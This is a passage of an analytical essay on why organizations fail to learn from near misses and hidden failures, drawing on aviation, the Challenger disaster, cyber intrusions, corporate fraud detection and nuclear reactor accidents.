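Airlines seem to behave in a similar way. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used a statistical model to compare each American carrier with itself over time, from 1990 to 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses that were obviously dangerous, but not after other near misses. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016), airlines take incidents such as fire on board and ice on the wings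 seriously, but not a plane rolling on the runway when it should be stopped.

Some of the improvement after an airline's own accidents may be regression to the mean. That would not explain why airlines improved after obvious near misses but not after subtle ones, so this difference is the more reliable result. It also supports the complaint that institutions prepare for the last disaster rather than the next one. In The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016), Madsen says that airlines paid more attention to risks that had already caused accidents than to those that might cause future ones.

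### The O-rings

NASA's space shuttle had two booster rockets, each built from stacked segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside. The design allowed for no damage to the rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one of them.

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) reconstructs how engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, responded to the O-ring damage. They calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and they had a second ring as a backup, so they classed the erosion as an acceptable risk. When worse damage appeared, they repeated the analysis and widened the limits. Vaughan, a sociologist, calls this the normalization of deviance, the gradual process by which people come to accept what they once would have called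 a failure. She argues that managers followed the rules closely, contrary to the popular story that they knowingly broke them, and that each decision looked reasonable because it differed so little from the one before.

In January 1985 a shuttle launched after a cold spell, with its booster joints at about 53 degrees Fahrenheit, and gas got past the first of the rings sealing a joint. A year later, the forecast for the morning of *Challenger*'s launch was just below freezing. According to Vice's *How Mistakes Were Made*, engineers at Thiokol, the booster's maker, told NASA the night before that nobody had tested the rings below 53 degrees and that they could not recommend launching. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that they had to prove "beyond a shadow of a doubt" that launching was unsafe, the reverse of the usual practice. Thiokol's managers then overruled them. *Challenger*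 broke up 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

The engineers had weakened their own case by focusing on the flights that had damaged the rings. Those flights had launched in both cool and warm weather, so temperature seemed to matter little. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. All four launches with joints below 65 degrees had damaged the rings, compared with three of about twenty warmer launches. The near misses were in the files, but people could see the pattern only by comparing them with the flights without damage.

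NASA had also misjudged the overall risk. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures coming mostly from working engineers and the lowest from managers. The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* only slightly favored the managers' estimate. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the chance of 24 successes in a row was 0.99 to the 24th power, or about 79 percent, and if it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was nearly 100 percent. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

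### Over the Potomac

Some of the best-documented near misses happened around Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, where helicopters followed a route along the Potomac River beneath the path of landing airliners. On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter collided there with a regional jet arriving from Wichita, Kansas, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) reports 15,214 close encounters near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024, before the collision. In each, a helicopter and a commercial airplane were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. That is about 13 a day, during a period with 944,179 airline operations. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

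These counts came from radar and don't distinguish the many legal encounters in which a pilot had the other aircraft in sight and had agreed to avoid it. Cockpit systems instructed pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights at the airport, against 21.7 nationally, so a ranking by that rate alone would have put other airports ahead of it for scrutiny.

Still, people had seen this particular danger. On May 24, 2013, a helicopter and a regional jet almost collided at the same place, in a scenario that The Air Current, an aviation news service, calls nearly identical. According to *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy's (2026) testimony to Congress as head of the NTSB, controllers in the airport's tower then formed a working group, which proposed moving or removing that part of the route. Senior FAA managers did not adopt the idea,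 and members of the group recalled getting little explanation. The group then asked to mark dangerous spots on the pilots' charts as "hotspots," but the FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground.

The reporting systems did not make up for this. NASA's confidential database held 33 reports of such encounters going back to 1988. In April 2024 a pilot wrote that a helicopter he never saw had passed about 300 feet below him, and asked for better separation. The Army's system contained no near misses from the area. From June 2022 to May 2025, FAA software that automatically picked out risky encounters flagged 874 around the airport. Reviewers classified none of them as near collisions because, as Homendy explains, they mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. The NRC's analysts would have asked how likely a collision had been.

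A helicopter on the official route, flying along the east bank at the maximum altitude of 200 feet, would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on the normal path to one of the runways. That left almost none of the spacing that Leveson and colleagues credit for the safety of air traffic control, and the system relied on pilots seeing one another in the dark. About half the helicopters on that stretch flew above the 200-foot limit at some point.

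A rough calculation helps explain why the arrangement felt safe. If one in 1,000 encounters as close as those 85 ended in a collision, the airport would have one about every 38 years, so a controller could work there for a whole career without seeing a collision.

The FAA removed that part of the route 44 days after the collision, having left it in place for more than 11 years after the 2013 near miss. Near misses also drew more attention. On May 1, 2025, another Army helicopter came within 0.4 miles and 200 feet of an airliner near the same airport, according to Fox 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*. The NTSB investigated the event, which before the January collision would have been one of about 390 a month inside the wider limits.

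### When a near miss is enough

Near misses can replace disasters only if the two share causes. Safety managers have often assumed that they do, following the insurance investigator Herbert Heinrich, who claimed in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. BP's refinery in Texas City had an unusually low injury rate in 2004, which its managers took as a sign of good safety. In March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people. Injuries such as slips and cuts had different causes from explosions. The relevant near misses were eight earlier releases of flammable vapor from the same stack, which BP had not properly investigated.

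People must also report the event, or instruments must record it, and the record must reach someone who can act. Protection from punishment helps, but it was not enough at Reagan airport. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, an NTSB presentation (Price, 2026), lists fear of retaliation for raising safety concerns among the problems in the FAA's air traffic organization. It also notes that there was no standard definition of a close encounter.

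The hardest condition to meet is that someone with authority must treat the event as a failure. On July 7, 2017, an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway where four loaded airliners were waiting. It descended to about 60 feet above the ground before its crew climbed away. Nobody was hurt, but the NTSB fully investigated the event, and the FAA stopped allowing visual approaches there at night when a neighboring parallel runway was closed. Reform followed without a disaster, as optimists hope, but this near miss was exceptionally frightening.

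Whether people notice less dramatic near misses depends heavily on what leaders appear to want. Design World, an engineering magazine, describes a study of two decades of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions, which found that people recognized near misses more often when leaders stressed safety over other goals such as efficiency. The effect may not last. Dillon writes that in the shuttle program, only an occasional large failure made people pay attention to anomalies again. If that is typical, paying attention to near misses can lengthen the time between disasters, but organizations may still need an occasional disaster to keep taking near misses seriously.

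## How many failures ever come to light: hidden intrusions and frauds

Computer intrusions and corporate frauds are a harder test of whether institutions can see their failures than near-collisions between aircraft, because someone is working to hide the failure. Two aircraft that almost collide leave a radar record, even if nobody studies it for years. A hacker tries to leave no record, and an executive who fakes the accounts tries to leave a false one.

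### Dwell time

Dwell time is the time between the start of an intrusion or other hidden failure and its discovery. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates breaches and publishes the median dwell time for its cases each year. ITWeb's *Global median dwell time declines to just over two weeks* (2023) defines the figure as the median number of days an attacker is present before detection.

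| Year | Median days | Year | Median days | Year | Median days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | 2016 | 99 | 2021 | 21 |
| 2012 | 243 | 2017 | 101 | 2022 | 16 |
| 2013 | 229 | 2018 | 78 | 2023 | 10 |
| 2014 | 205 | 2019 | 56 | 2024 | 11 |
| 2015 | 146 | 2020 | 24 | 2025 | 14 |

This looks like a success. Victims also detect more of the intrusions themselves, up from 31 percent in Mandiant's 2014 figures, according to eWeek's *Breach Detection Time Is Dropping, FireEye Finds* (2015), to 52 percent in 2025, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026).

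But an intrusion has a dwell time only if somebody finds it. Suppose attackers break into 100 companies and 60 find out. The median for all 100 is about the dwell time of the 50th-quickest discovery, near the slow end of the 60. If only 40 find out, the whole group has no median, because more than half the victims never learn of the intrusion. Mandiant can publish a median only for discovered intrusions, and that could be 14 days in either case.

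The median also depends on which kinds of attack are common. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand payment, so they have to announce themselves. In 2025 they were the first to alert the victim in 44 percent of Mandiant's ransomware cases. Spies stay quiet, and the median for espionage cases that year was 122 days. Intrusions that used a hidden access program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average. If every spy stayed for 100 days and every ransomware gang for five, raising the number of ransomware cases from 40 to 60 in every 100 known cases would cut the median from 100 days to five, even though nobody had found any spy sooner.

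Intelligent CIO Europe mentioned a rise in ransom and other immediately visible attacks when it reported the 2018 figure. A similar rise probably also explains some of the sudden drops. HITB's *Mandiant*, for example, reports a drop from 76 days to 21 in the Asia-Pacific region in a single year, and defenders across a whole region are unlikely to have become more than three times as fast in that time.

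Some omissions from breach statistics make defenders look worse than they are. In CIO's *Firms detect breaches sooner, but attackers have gotten nastier*, a Mandiant executive says that if a company catches a breach itself and shuts it down within days, the case never enters the statistics. Better detection can also raise the median dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected, because every old intrusion that investigators uncover adds a long dwell time to the data. Mandiant attributes the median's rise from 11 to 14 days mainly to espionage and to North Koreans hired as remote IT workers.

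An intrusion found late is also harder to diagnose. Many organizations keep their logs, the automatic records of network activity, for only 90 days. Kutscher (2026) points out in *M-Trends 2026* that investigators who discover a 400-day-old intrusion in such a network cannot see how the attacker got in. They can remove the attacker but may not know what to fix.

### SolarWinds

In September 2019 hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service got into the network of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion software helps large organizations monitor their computers. They may have been looking around since January 2019. They slipped their own code into Orion as the company built it, and from March 2020 SolarWinds sent the altered software to its customers as a routine update. Nearly 18,000 of them installed it. The hackers then further explored the customers that interested them most,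 including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

The security company FireEye, a SolarWinds customer that then owned Mandiant, discovered the intrusion in late 2020. Its staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account, and when they called him, he said it wasn't his. They traced the intruder to the Orion update and announced the finding on December 13, about 15 months after the hackers had entered SolarWinds.

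The SolarWinds breach could have come to light sooner. The journalist Kim Zetter reported in *Wired* in 2023 that the US Justice Department had noticed strange traffic in May 2020 from a server running the company's Orion software. The department called in Mandiant, and investigators asked SolarWinds about the traffic, but the company's engineers found no flaw in their code. The inquiry ended without anyone realizing that thousands of other customers had the same problem, and the breach stayed hidden for another six months.

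Reform came quickly once the breach was public. In May 2021 President Biden ordered federal agencies to keep better logs and software suppliers to show that they developed their products securely. He also ordered the creation of a board to investigate major cyber incidents. Part of the reform has since weakened, in line with Coffee's curve. In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped the requirement for suppliers' security statements and left the matter to each agency.

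### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the US government disclosed that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had broken into American infrastructure companies. *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a February advisory from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, reported that the hackers had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. They must have entered those networks by early 2019, before the SolarWinds breach began, and nobody publicly identified the campaign until long after that breach ended.

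The hackers got in mostly through routers, firewalls and similar devices connected to the internet. They then logged in with stolen passwords and used administrative tools already on the victims' computers, a method called living off the land, which left little malicious software for scanners to find. They sometimes deleted logs and seem to have avoided using some stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login would have looked odd. After that they did little except return occasionally to steal new passwords.

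American agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt power, water, transport or communications during a future conflict. In one case the hackers had reached a control system and could have moved to a second. If the agencies are right, the harm would have stayed near zero for years and then come all at once, with no small losses to learn from beforehand.

Victims often learned of an intrusion from someone else. In November 2023 the FBI telephoned the manager of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, about an intrusion into its network. Investigators later found that the intruders had been there since February, more than 300 days.

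The response was mostly advice. CISA (2024) and its partners published guidance on how to recognize living off the land, and urged companies to install security updates and turn on logging. The FBI obtained court permission to remove the group's software from hundreds of hijacked home and office routers. The Environmental Protection Agency had tried to make states check the cybersecurity of water systems, but withdrew the requirement in October 2023 after several states and water associations sued. Even after the government had discovered the failure and explained it publicly, many utilities did not have to act on it.

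### The Microsoft email breach

Discovery was much faster in the third case. In May 2023 another Chinese group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, began reading email at 22 organizations around the world. Its targets included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that the hackers had a signing key, a secret code Microsoft used to confirm its customers' identities. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw let the hackers use it to open almost any business mailbox that Microsoft hosted.

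Security staff at the State Department noticed something odd on June 15. The next day, a rule they had written to monitor a log of mailbox access, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi," raised alerts. The rule had raised false alarms before, but they investigated anyway and called Microsoft. The log came only with a more expensive license, which the department had bought. Microsoft had not detected the theft, and found the other 21 victims only after this call.

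The hackers had been in the mailboxes for about a month when the State Department noticed, but the intrusion may have begun earlier, with the theft of the Microsoft key they used. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. The company considered 46 explanations for the theft without establishing how or when it happened. In September 2023 it announced a likely cause. It acknowledged to the Board in November that the announcement was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until the following March.

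In July 2023, Microsoft agreed to give customers without the expensive license access to more logs. Greene (2025) recounts in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* that after the Board criticized Microsoft's security culture, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to "Do Security" whenever security conflicted with another priority. Greene led the White House team that drafted the order creating the Board, so he is not a neutral judge, but few government advisory bodies get such concrete reforms from a company that size.

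### The crash investigators who were sent home

The Board, loosely modeled on the NTSB, brought together officials and private experts and began work in February 2022. Biden ordered it to start with SolarWinds, but it never reviewed that case. Instead, it reviewed a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, then the hacking group Lapsus$, then the Microsoft breach.

The Board was much weaker than the NTSB. It had no power to demand evidence and could take only the cases that the president or senior officials assigned. Many members worked for technology companies and often had to withdraw because of conflicts of interest. Greene adds that companies hit by an attack worried that CISA, which was helping them recover, would pass what they said to the Board. Unlike a crash, an intrusion may still be under way when an inquiry begins, and the investigators can get in the way of the people trying to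 stop it.

The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies, when the new Trump administration dismissed all its members in January 2025. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes a memo that gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources." The next month, a senior official told senators that the government would rebuild the Board "at the right time," according to Cybersecurity Dive. The order that created the Board remains in force, but it still had no members in late November 2026 (Hanson 2026, *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*).

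Nothing had replaced it. In September 2026 Senator Ed Markey proposed an independent board with subpoena power to investigate cyberattacks, including those driven by AI (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). In November a Republican and a Democrat in the House introduced a bill for a similar board inside CISA. Both bills are in committee and will lapse unless Congress passes them before January 3, 2027.

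That same November, Microsoft's email service, the FAA's network, JPMorgan Chase and a classified network at the National Security Agency all had serious failures within six days. Officials said they had no evidence of an attack, and Microsoft published its own account of the email failure. Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, complains that the public has only the explanations of the organizations that failed. Those explanations may well be accurate, but the Microsoft breach is a reason for caution, because the company left a wrong explanation in public for six months while an outside body was questioning it. The old Board might not have reviewed these failures, since it never reviewed an accidental outage.

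### How many frauds stay hidden

Nobody has a good estimate of how many computer intrusions go undiscovered. Researchers do have one for corporate fraud, because Arthur Andersen, which audited about a fifth of large American listed companies in 2001, collapsed after Enron. Its clients had to hire new auditors, who were anxious not to inherit the next scandal. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also examined these companies closely.

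In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the new scrutiny of former Andersen clients to estimate how many frauds normally escape notice. They compared 353 of these clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only frauds that began by the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003, so the scrutiny could have exposed these frauds but not deterred anyone from starting them.

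In any group, the share of companies caught equals the share committing fraud multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients, then

normal detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

If investigators caught one percent of the other companies and three percent of Andersen's, for example, the normal detection rate would be a third. The estimates ranged from 29 percent for frauds that auditors exposed to 52 percent for cases that the SEC pursued. The researchers most trusted the two measures that new auditors were best placed to influence, auditor-exposed frauds and corrections to published accounts. Together these gave a detection rate of 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent.

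In an average year from 1998 to 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. If a third of such frauds are detected, about 10 percent of large companies were committing one, with a range of 7 to 14 percent. The detection rate for this type of case was 47 percent, which would give only about 7 percent, but the researchers consider that rate too high because new auditors would not uncover things like price fixing. An earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), put the detection rate at a quarter and the share of companies committing fraud at one in seven. The frauds are alleged, since the companies settled these cases out of court.

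The estimate that a third of frauds are normally detected assumes that scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed every fraud. If some stayed hidden even then, the normal detection rate is lower than a third.

The other assumption, that Andersen's clients had been no more fraudulent than anyone else's, could bias the result the other way. The researchers compared the two groups before the collapse on eight measures and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. But four of the measures count frauds already caught, and the other four are scores based on how closely a company's accounts resemble those of known manipulators. If Andersen had overlooked more fraud than other auditors, its clients might still have looked normal on all eight. The two groups also had similar rates of exposed fraud in 2004 to 2006, which suggests that Andersen's clients were not in lines of business especially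 prone to fraud. But they had new auditors by then, so the similar rates are weak evidence about what Andersen had let them do.

The one-third estimate is therefore rough, but it would have to be very wrong for most frauds to come to light. It also helps in judging whether Sarbanes-Oxley was worth its cost, which remains unresolved. The researchers put the annual cost of fraud at $254 billion in 2004 and the cost of complying with the Act at about $20 billion. By their calculation, the Act would pay for itself if it prevented about one fraud in ten.

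### What a falling count can mean

Hidden failures make it hard to tell from the number of known cases whether a reform has worked. Suppose that 100 failures happen each year and people detect a third of them, so the authorities know of about 33. After a reform, the number of known cases falls to 20. If people still detect a third, the true number has fallen to 60 and the reform has done a lot of good. But if detection has dropped to a fifth, there are still 100 failures, and if it has dropped to 13 percent, there are more than 150.

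A regulator could estimate the detection rate by thoroughly inspecting organizations chosen at random. Suppose 20 failures are already known across all organizations, and the inspections find 15. If five of those 15 were already known, ordinary detection catches about a third of failures, so the 20 known cases imply about 60 in all. If only three were known, it catches about a fifth, and the total is about 100. Chance could easily account for the difference between five and three, so in practice the sample would have to be larger. Andersen's collapse accidentally gave researchers something like this inspection, but regulators seldom arrange one because it is expensive and tends to produce embarrassing results.

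Without such a check, a regulator that loses half its investigators will probably report fewer violations, and its budget committee may take the drop as proof that the problem is shrinking. When the FBI moved agents away from financial crime after September 11, it became less able to tell how much of it there was.

### Getting better at catching the last kind

The failures that people catch also differ from those they miss. Designers of controls study known cases, so their controls work best against similar failures. Suppose there are 50 noisy intrusions a year, of which defenders catch 60 percent, and 50 quiet ones, of which they catch 10 percent. They will know of 35 intrusions, 30 of them noisy, and anyone who designs defenses from this record will concentrate on noisy intrusions. Suppose defenders then begin catching 80 percent of the noisy ones and attackers change their methods in response,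 so the next year brings 30 noisy intrusions and 70 quiet ones. Defenders now catch 24 noisy intrusions and seven quiet ones. Their overall detection rate has fallen from 35 to 31 percent, even though they catch a larger share of noisy intrusions and the same share of quiet ones. Because they know of fewer intrusions, they may also think that intrusions have become rarer.

Something like this seems to have happened in real networks. Security companies built tools that detect malicious software on laptops and servers, partly by comparing it with software from earlier attacks. Volt Typhoon used hardly any malicious software, and Mandiant reports that spies increasingly hide in routers and other network equipment that cannot run these tools. Mandiant recommends looking for unusual behavior by legitimate accounts, as the State Department's rule did, because that can reveal an intruder whose methods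 nobody has seen before. This approach produces more false alarms, which somebody has to keep investigating.

Criminals and spies target the gaps that the last reform left open, whereas accidents do not adapt to reform. Strengthening an airliner's windows did not make metal fatigue move to another part of the plane, which is one reason aviation's lessons have lasted so well.

### Luck and outsiders

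The optimistic reply is that hidden failures can come to light in too many ways for any attacker or executive to block them all. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied reported frauds at large American companies from 1996 to 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a large part in detecting them, while investors, auditors and the SEC, whose job it is to find fraud, were not the main detectors. People were more likely to come forward if they had good access to information or could earn a reward, so governments can encourage whistleblowing by paying for it.

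The intrusions support the reply up to a point. An unfamiliar phone exposed the SolarWinds hackers, and a homemade alert exposed the hackers who stole Microsoft's key. Having many kinds of detectors also weakens the selection effect, since a journalist or a suspicious colleague is not looking for a match with the last case. Ashby's law of requisite variety likewise suggests that defenders need varied ways of noticing trouble as well as varied responses to it.

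But the reply rests on cases that came to light, which cannot show how many stayed hidden. The fraud researchers found that employees and journalists expose many frauds, and later estimated that about two thirds go undetected. Outsiders who do spot a fraud also need someone in authority to listen. The analyst Harry Markopolos first warned the SEC about Bernard Madoff in 2000, eight years before the fraud collapsed.

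Madoff's scheme ended in the crisis of 2008, when clients asked for more money than it had. Many frauds have a similar limit, since someone eventually wants to be paid. Espionage has no such limit, because a stolen email is still in its owner's mailbox. An intruder waiting for a war has every reason to avoid notice until the war starts.

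## What three reactor disasters could teach

Nobody can hide a reactor disaster for long, although the Soviet government tried for almost three days in 1986. But nuclear power has had few disasters to learn from. There are only a few hundred reactors, they vary more than jetliners do, and in seven decades they have had three accidents that most people could name: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. All three led to large reforms, but each followed a milder warning that engineers had studied and that had not prompted the crucial repair.

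### Three Mile Island

On September 24, 1977, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the supply of water to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but stuck open, so cooling water drained out through it. Steam forming elsewhere in the cooling system pushed water into the pressurizer, a connected tank whose water level the operators were watching. Seeing the level rise, they concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency pumps. The plant was running at only about 9 percent of full power, someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, and no harm followed.

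Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor that day, gives a first-hand account in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* and defends the crew who faced the same situation 18 months later. On March 28, 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, also a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost its feedwater while running at nearly full power. The same kind of valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. They too cut back the pumps. More than two hours passed before anyone stopped the leak, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped.

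President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. It criticized the operators' training and procedures, and found that the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had disregarded several warnings that operators needed clear instructions for such an event. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox had asked for these instructions 13 months before the accident. The company had not told its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants.

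*Three Mile Island*, by the NRC's historian J. Samuel Walker, calls the accident the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. Afterward, the NRC required better training, more simulators and emergency plans for the surrounding area. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures, which had told operators what to do only once they had worked out which accident they were having. The new procedures told them how to respond to the readings in front of them, so that they could keep the core covered with water even if they had misdiagnosed the problem, which in Ashby's terms let one response handle many disturbances.

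Kemeny's commission also wanted the industry to set its own standards of excellence and send operators to accredited training programs, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island* by NEI, the industry's trade body. The power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of 1979. It sends teams of experienced staff to inspect each plant every couple of years and circulates reports of unusual events, which nobody had done for the one at Davis-Besse.

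### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactors were RBMKs, a Soviet type that used water to cool the fuel and graphite to sustain the chain reaction. In most Western reactors water does both jobs, so the reaction dies down if the water boils away. In an RBMK at low power, boiling sped the reaction up. The control rods were also flawed, because a length of graphite hung below the part of each rod that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod started down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and briefly strengthened the reaction there. Pressing the emergency shutdown button with nearly all the rods raised could therefore increase the power.

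On April 26, 1986, the crew of Chernobyl's Unit 4 was testing whether a turbine could run the cooling pumps while it coasted to a stop. They had let the power fall too far and raised almost every control rod to recover it. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and explosions destroyed the reactor. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. Estimates of eventual cancer deaths start at about 4,000.

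In the summer of 1986, Soviet officials told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that Chernobyl's operators had broken the rules. The agency largely changed its view in 1992, when *The Chernobyl Accident* withdrew several of the accusations against the crew and gave more weight to the reactor's design and to a system that had never explained the reactor's dangers to its operators.

Others had known about those dangers. In late 1975 an RBMK at Leningrad overheated at low power and melted part of its fuel, but the authorities kept the accident secret, and operators elsewhere learned little about it. In December 1983 engineers starting up the Ignalina plant in Lithuania measured the rod effect directly. According to Chornobyl NPP's own account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, engineers also measured it that month at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded.

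According to a letter translated on the website Forgotten Chernobyl, lowering 24 emergency rods at Ignalina at first added 0.03β of reactivity, where β is the small share of neutrons that a reactor emits after a delay. An excess of one whole β can multiply a reactor's power many times within a second, so the tests had found about 3 percent of a catastrophic amount. The effect was much larger with nearly all the rods raised and the core in the state the crew had created. The chief designer promised the other plants limits on how many rods operators could fully raise, but the IAEA found that the promise had not been kept. People apparently believed that the conditions in which the flaw would matter would never occur.

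After the accident, engineers modified every remaining RBMK by using more highly enriched fuel, adding neutron absorbers, redesigning the control rods and speeding up the shutdown system. In 1989 plant operators from both sides of the Cold War founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which does for the world roughly what INPO does for the United States. Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, governments report on their plants and question one another's reports, but the treaty has no inspectors or penalties.

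Chernobyl is a borderline case of a survivable failure. World Nuclear Association's *Chernobyl Accident 1986* cites Mikhail Gorbachev's view that the accident did more than his reforms to bring down the Soviet Union. If he was right, the accident helped destroy the state that most needed to learn from it, which dissolved less than six years later. The plants, the engineers and the IAEA survived and made the changes.

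### Fukushima

On the evening of December 27, 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dikes of the Blayais nuclear plant in southwestern France. According to a commentary from AESJ, Japan's atomic energy society, all four reactors lost one of their two outside power supplies, and two reactors lost both. Emergency diesel generators took over. Water got into Units 1 and 2 and disabled some of their safety pumps, but the reactors shut down safely. *Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, by James Acton and Mark Hibbs, reports that European countries then greatly strengthened their plants against extreme natural events. Japanese operators knew about Blayais, and Acton and Hibbs think the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) could and should have upgraded its Fukushima Daiichi plant too.

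TEPCO also had a more direct warning. Its 2008 simulations suggested a tsunami could rise more than 15 meters at the plant, which it had designed for about six. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2012), the company did not follow up the results and told the regulator about them only on March 7, 2011. Four days later, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and a tsunami of about 14 meters flooded most of its generators, batteries and switchgear, and three reactor cores melted. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicenter but survived because another company had built it nearly 14 meters above the sea.

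A commission of the Japanese parliament called the Fukushima disaster man-made and blamed collusion between TEPCO, the government and the regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan replaced the regulator with an independent one in 2012 and required every plant to meet new standards before it could restart. The European Union ran stress tests to assess how each of its reactors would cope with floods, earthquakes and blackouts worse than its designers had assumed. The NRC ordered American plants to keep portable pumps and generators, and the industry stocked more in two national depots. Portable equipment is a good example of Wildavsky's resilience, since a spare generator works whatever caused the blackout. In 2019, however, the NRC voted 3 to 2 against requiring plants to protect this equipment from floods and earthquakes as large as those the plants' own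 new studies had found possible.

Some of the response probably did more harm than the danger it addressed. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that Japan's shutdown of all its reactors raised electricity prices, which led people to heat their homes less, and that the extra deaths in cold weather outnumbered those from the Fukushima accident.

### Why the warnings did not travel

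The warning from Davis-Besse was lost because nobody was responsible for passing it on. The plant's owner, the manufacturer and the NRC each had part of the information, and a harmless event at low power did not look urgent. INPO's event reports would probably have solved this problem. In the Soviet Union, the problems were secrecy and an unkept promise, and WANO and the Convention would have helped with the secrecy.

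By 1999 all these channels existed, and news of the flood at the Blayais plant in France reached Japan. It made no difference at Fukushima because TEPCO had reasons to ignore it and its regulator did not insist that it act. New defenses cost money, and admitting that a plant was vulnerable invited lawsuits. Each round of reform had repaired the channel that failed the time before, which resembles the pattern Romano describes. The channels were still worth building, because European plants did use the lessons of the Blayais flood.

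### Three accidents in 21,000 reactor-years

A reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year. The world had accumulated about 14,400 reactor-years by the time of Fukushima. With about 430 reactors operating each year since then, the total comes to about 21,000 at the end of 2026, so three accidents give a rate of 1.4 per 10,000 reactor-years.

An accident rate estimated from three accidents is very uncertain. If accidents follow a Poisson distribution, the 95 percent interval runs from the rate at which three or more accidents would have a 2.5 percent chance to the rate at which three or fewer would have the same chance. The estimate also depends on what counts as an accident.

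| What counts | Number | Rate per 10,000 reactor-years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three accidents | 3 | 1.4 | 0.3 to 4.2 |
| Cores that melted in them | 5 | 2.4 | 0.8 to 5.6 |
| All known core melts in power reactors | 11 | 5.2 | 2.6 to 9.4 |

The last row uses the count in *General Conclusions*, a chapter in a book on nuclear accidents. That count includes partial melts in early and experimental designs, which are weak evidence about modern plants. The interval in the middle row is too narrow, because one tsunami melted three cores and the formula treats the melts as independent events. The first row is the best guide to how often a disaster happens. For a fleet of 430 reactors, it implies one about every 16 years, with a range from one every 79 years to one every five or six.

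The industry's predictions are lower. Risk assessments typically estimate one core-damage accident per 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, according to the same chapter. For new designs, *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, from the antinuclear group WISE International, cites makers' estimates of one per 1.6 million reactor-years for the French EPR and about one per two million for the American AP1000. If the true average had been one per 10,000, the chance of three or more accidents by now would be about 35 percent, so the record is consistent with that rate. At one per 100,000, the chance would be about 0.13 percent.

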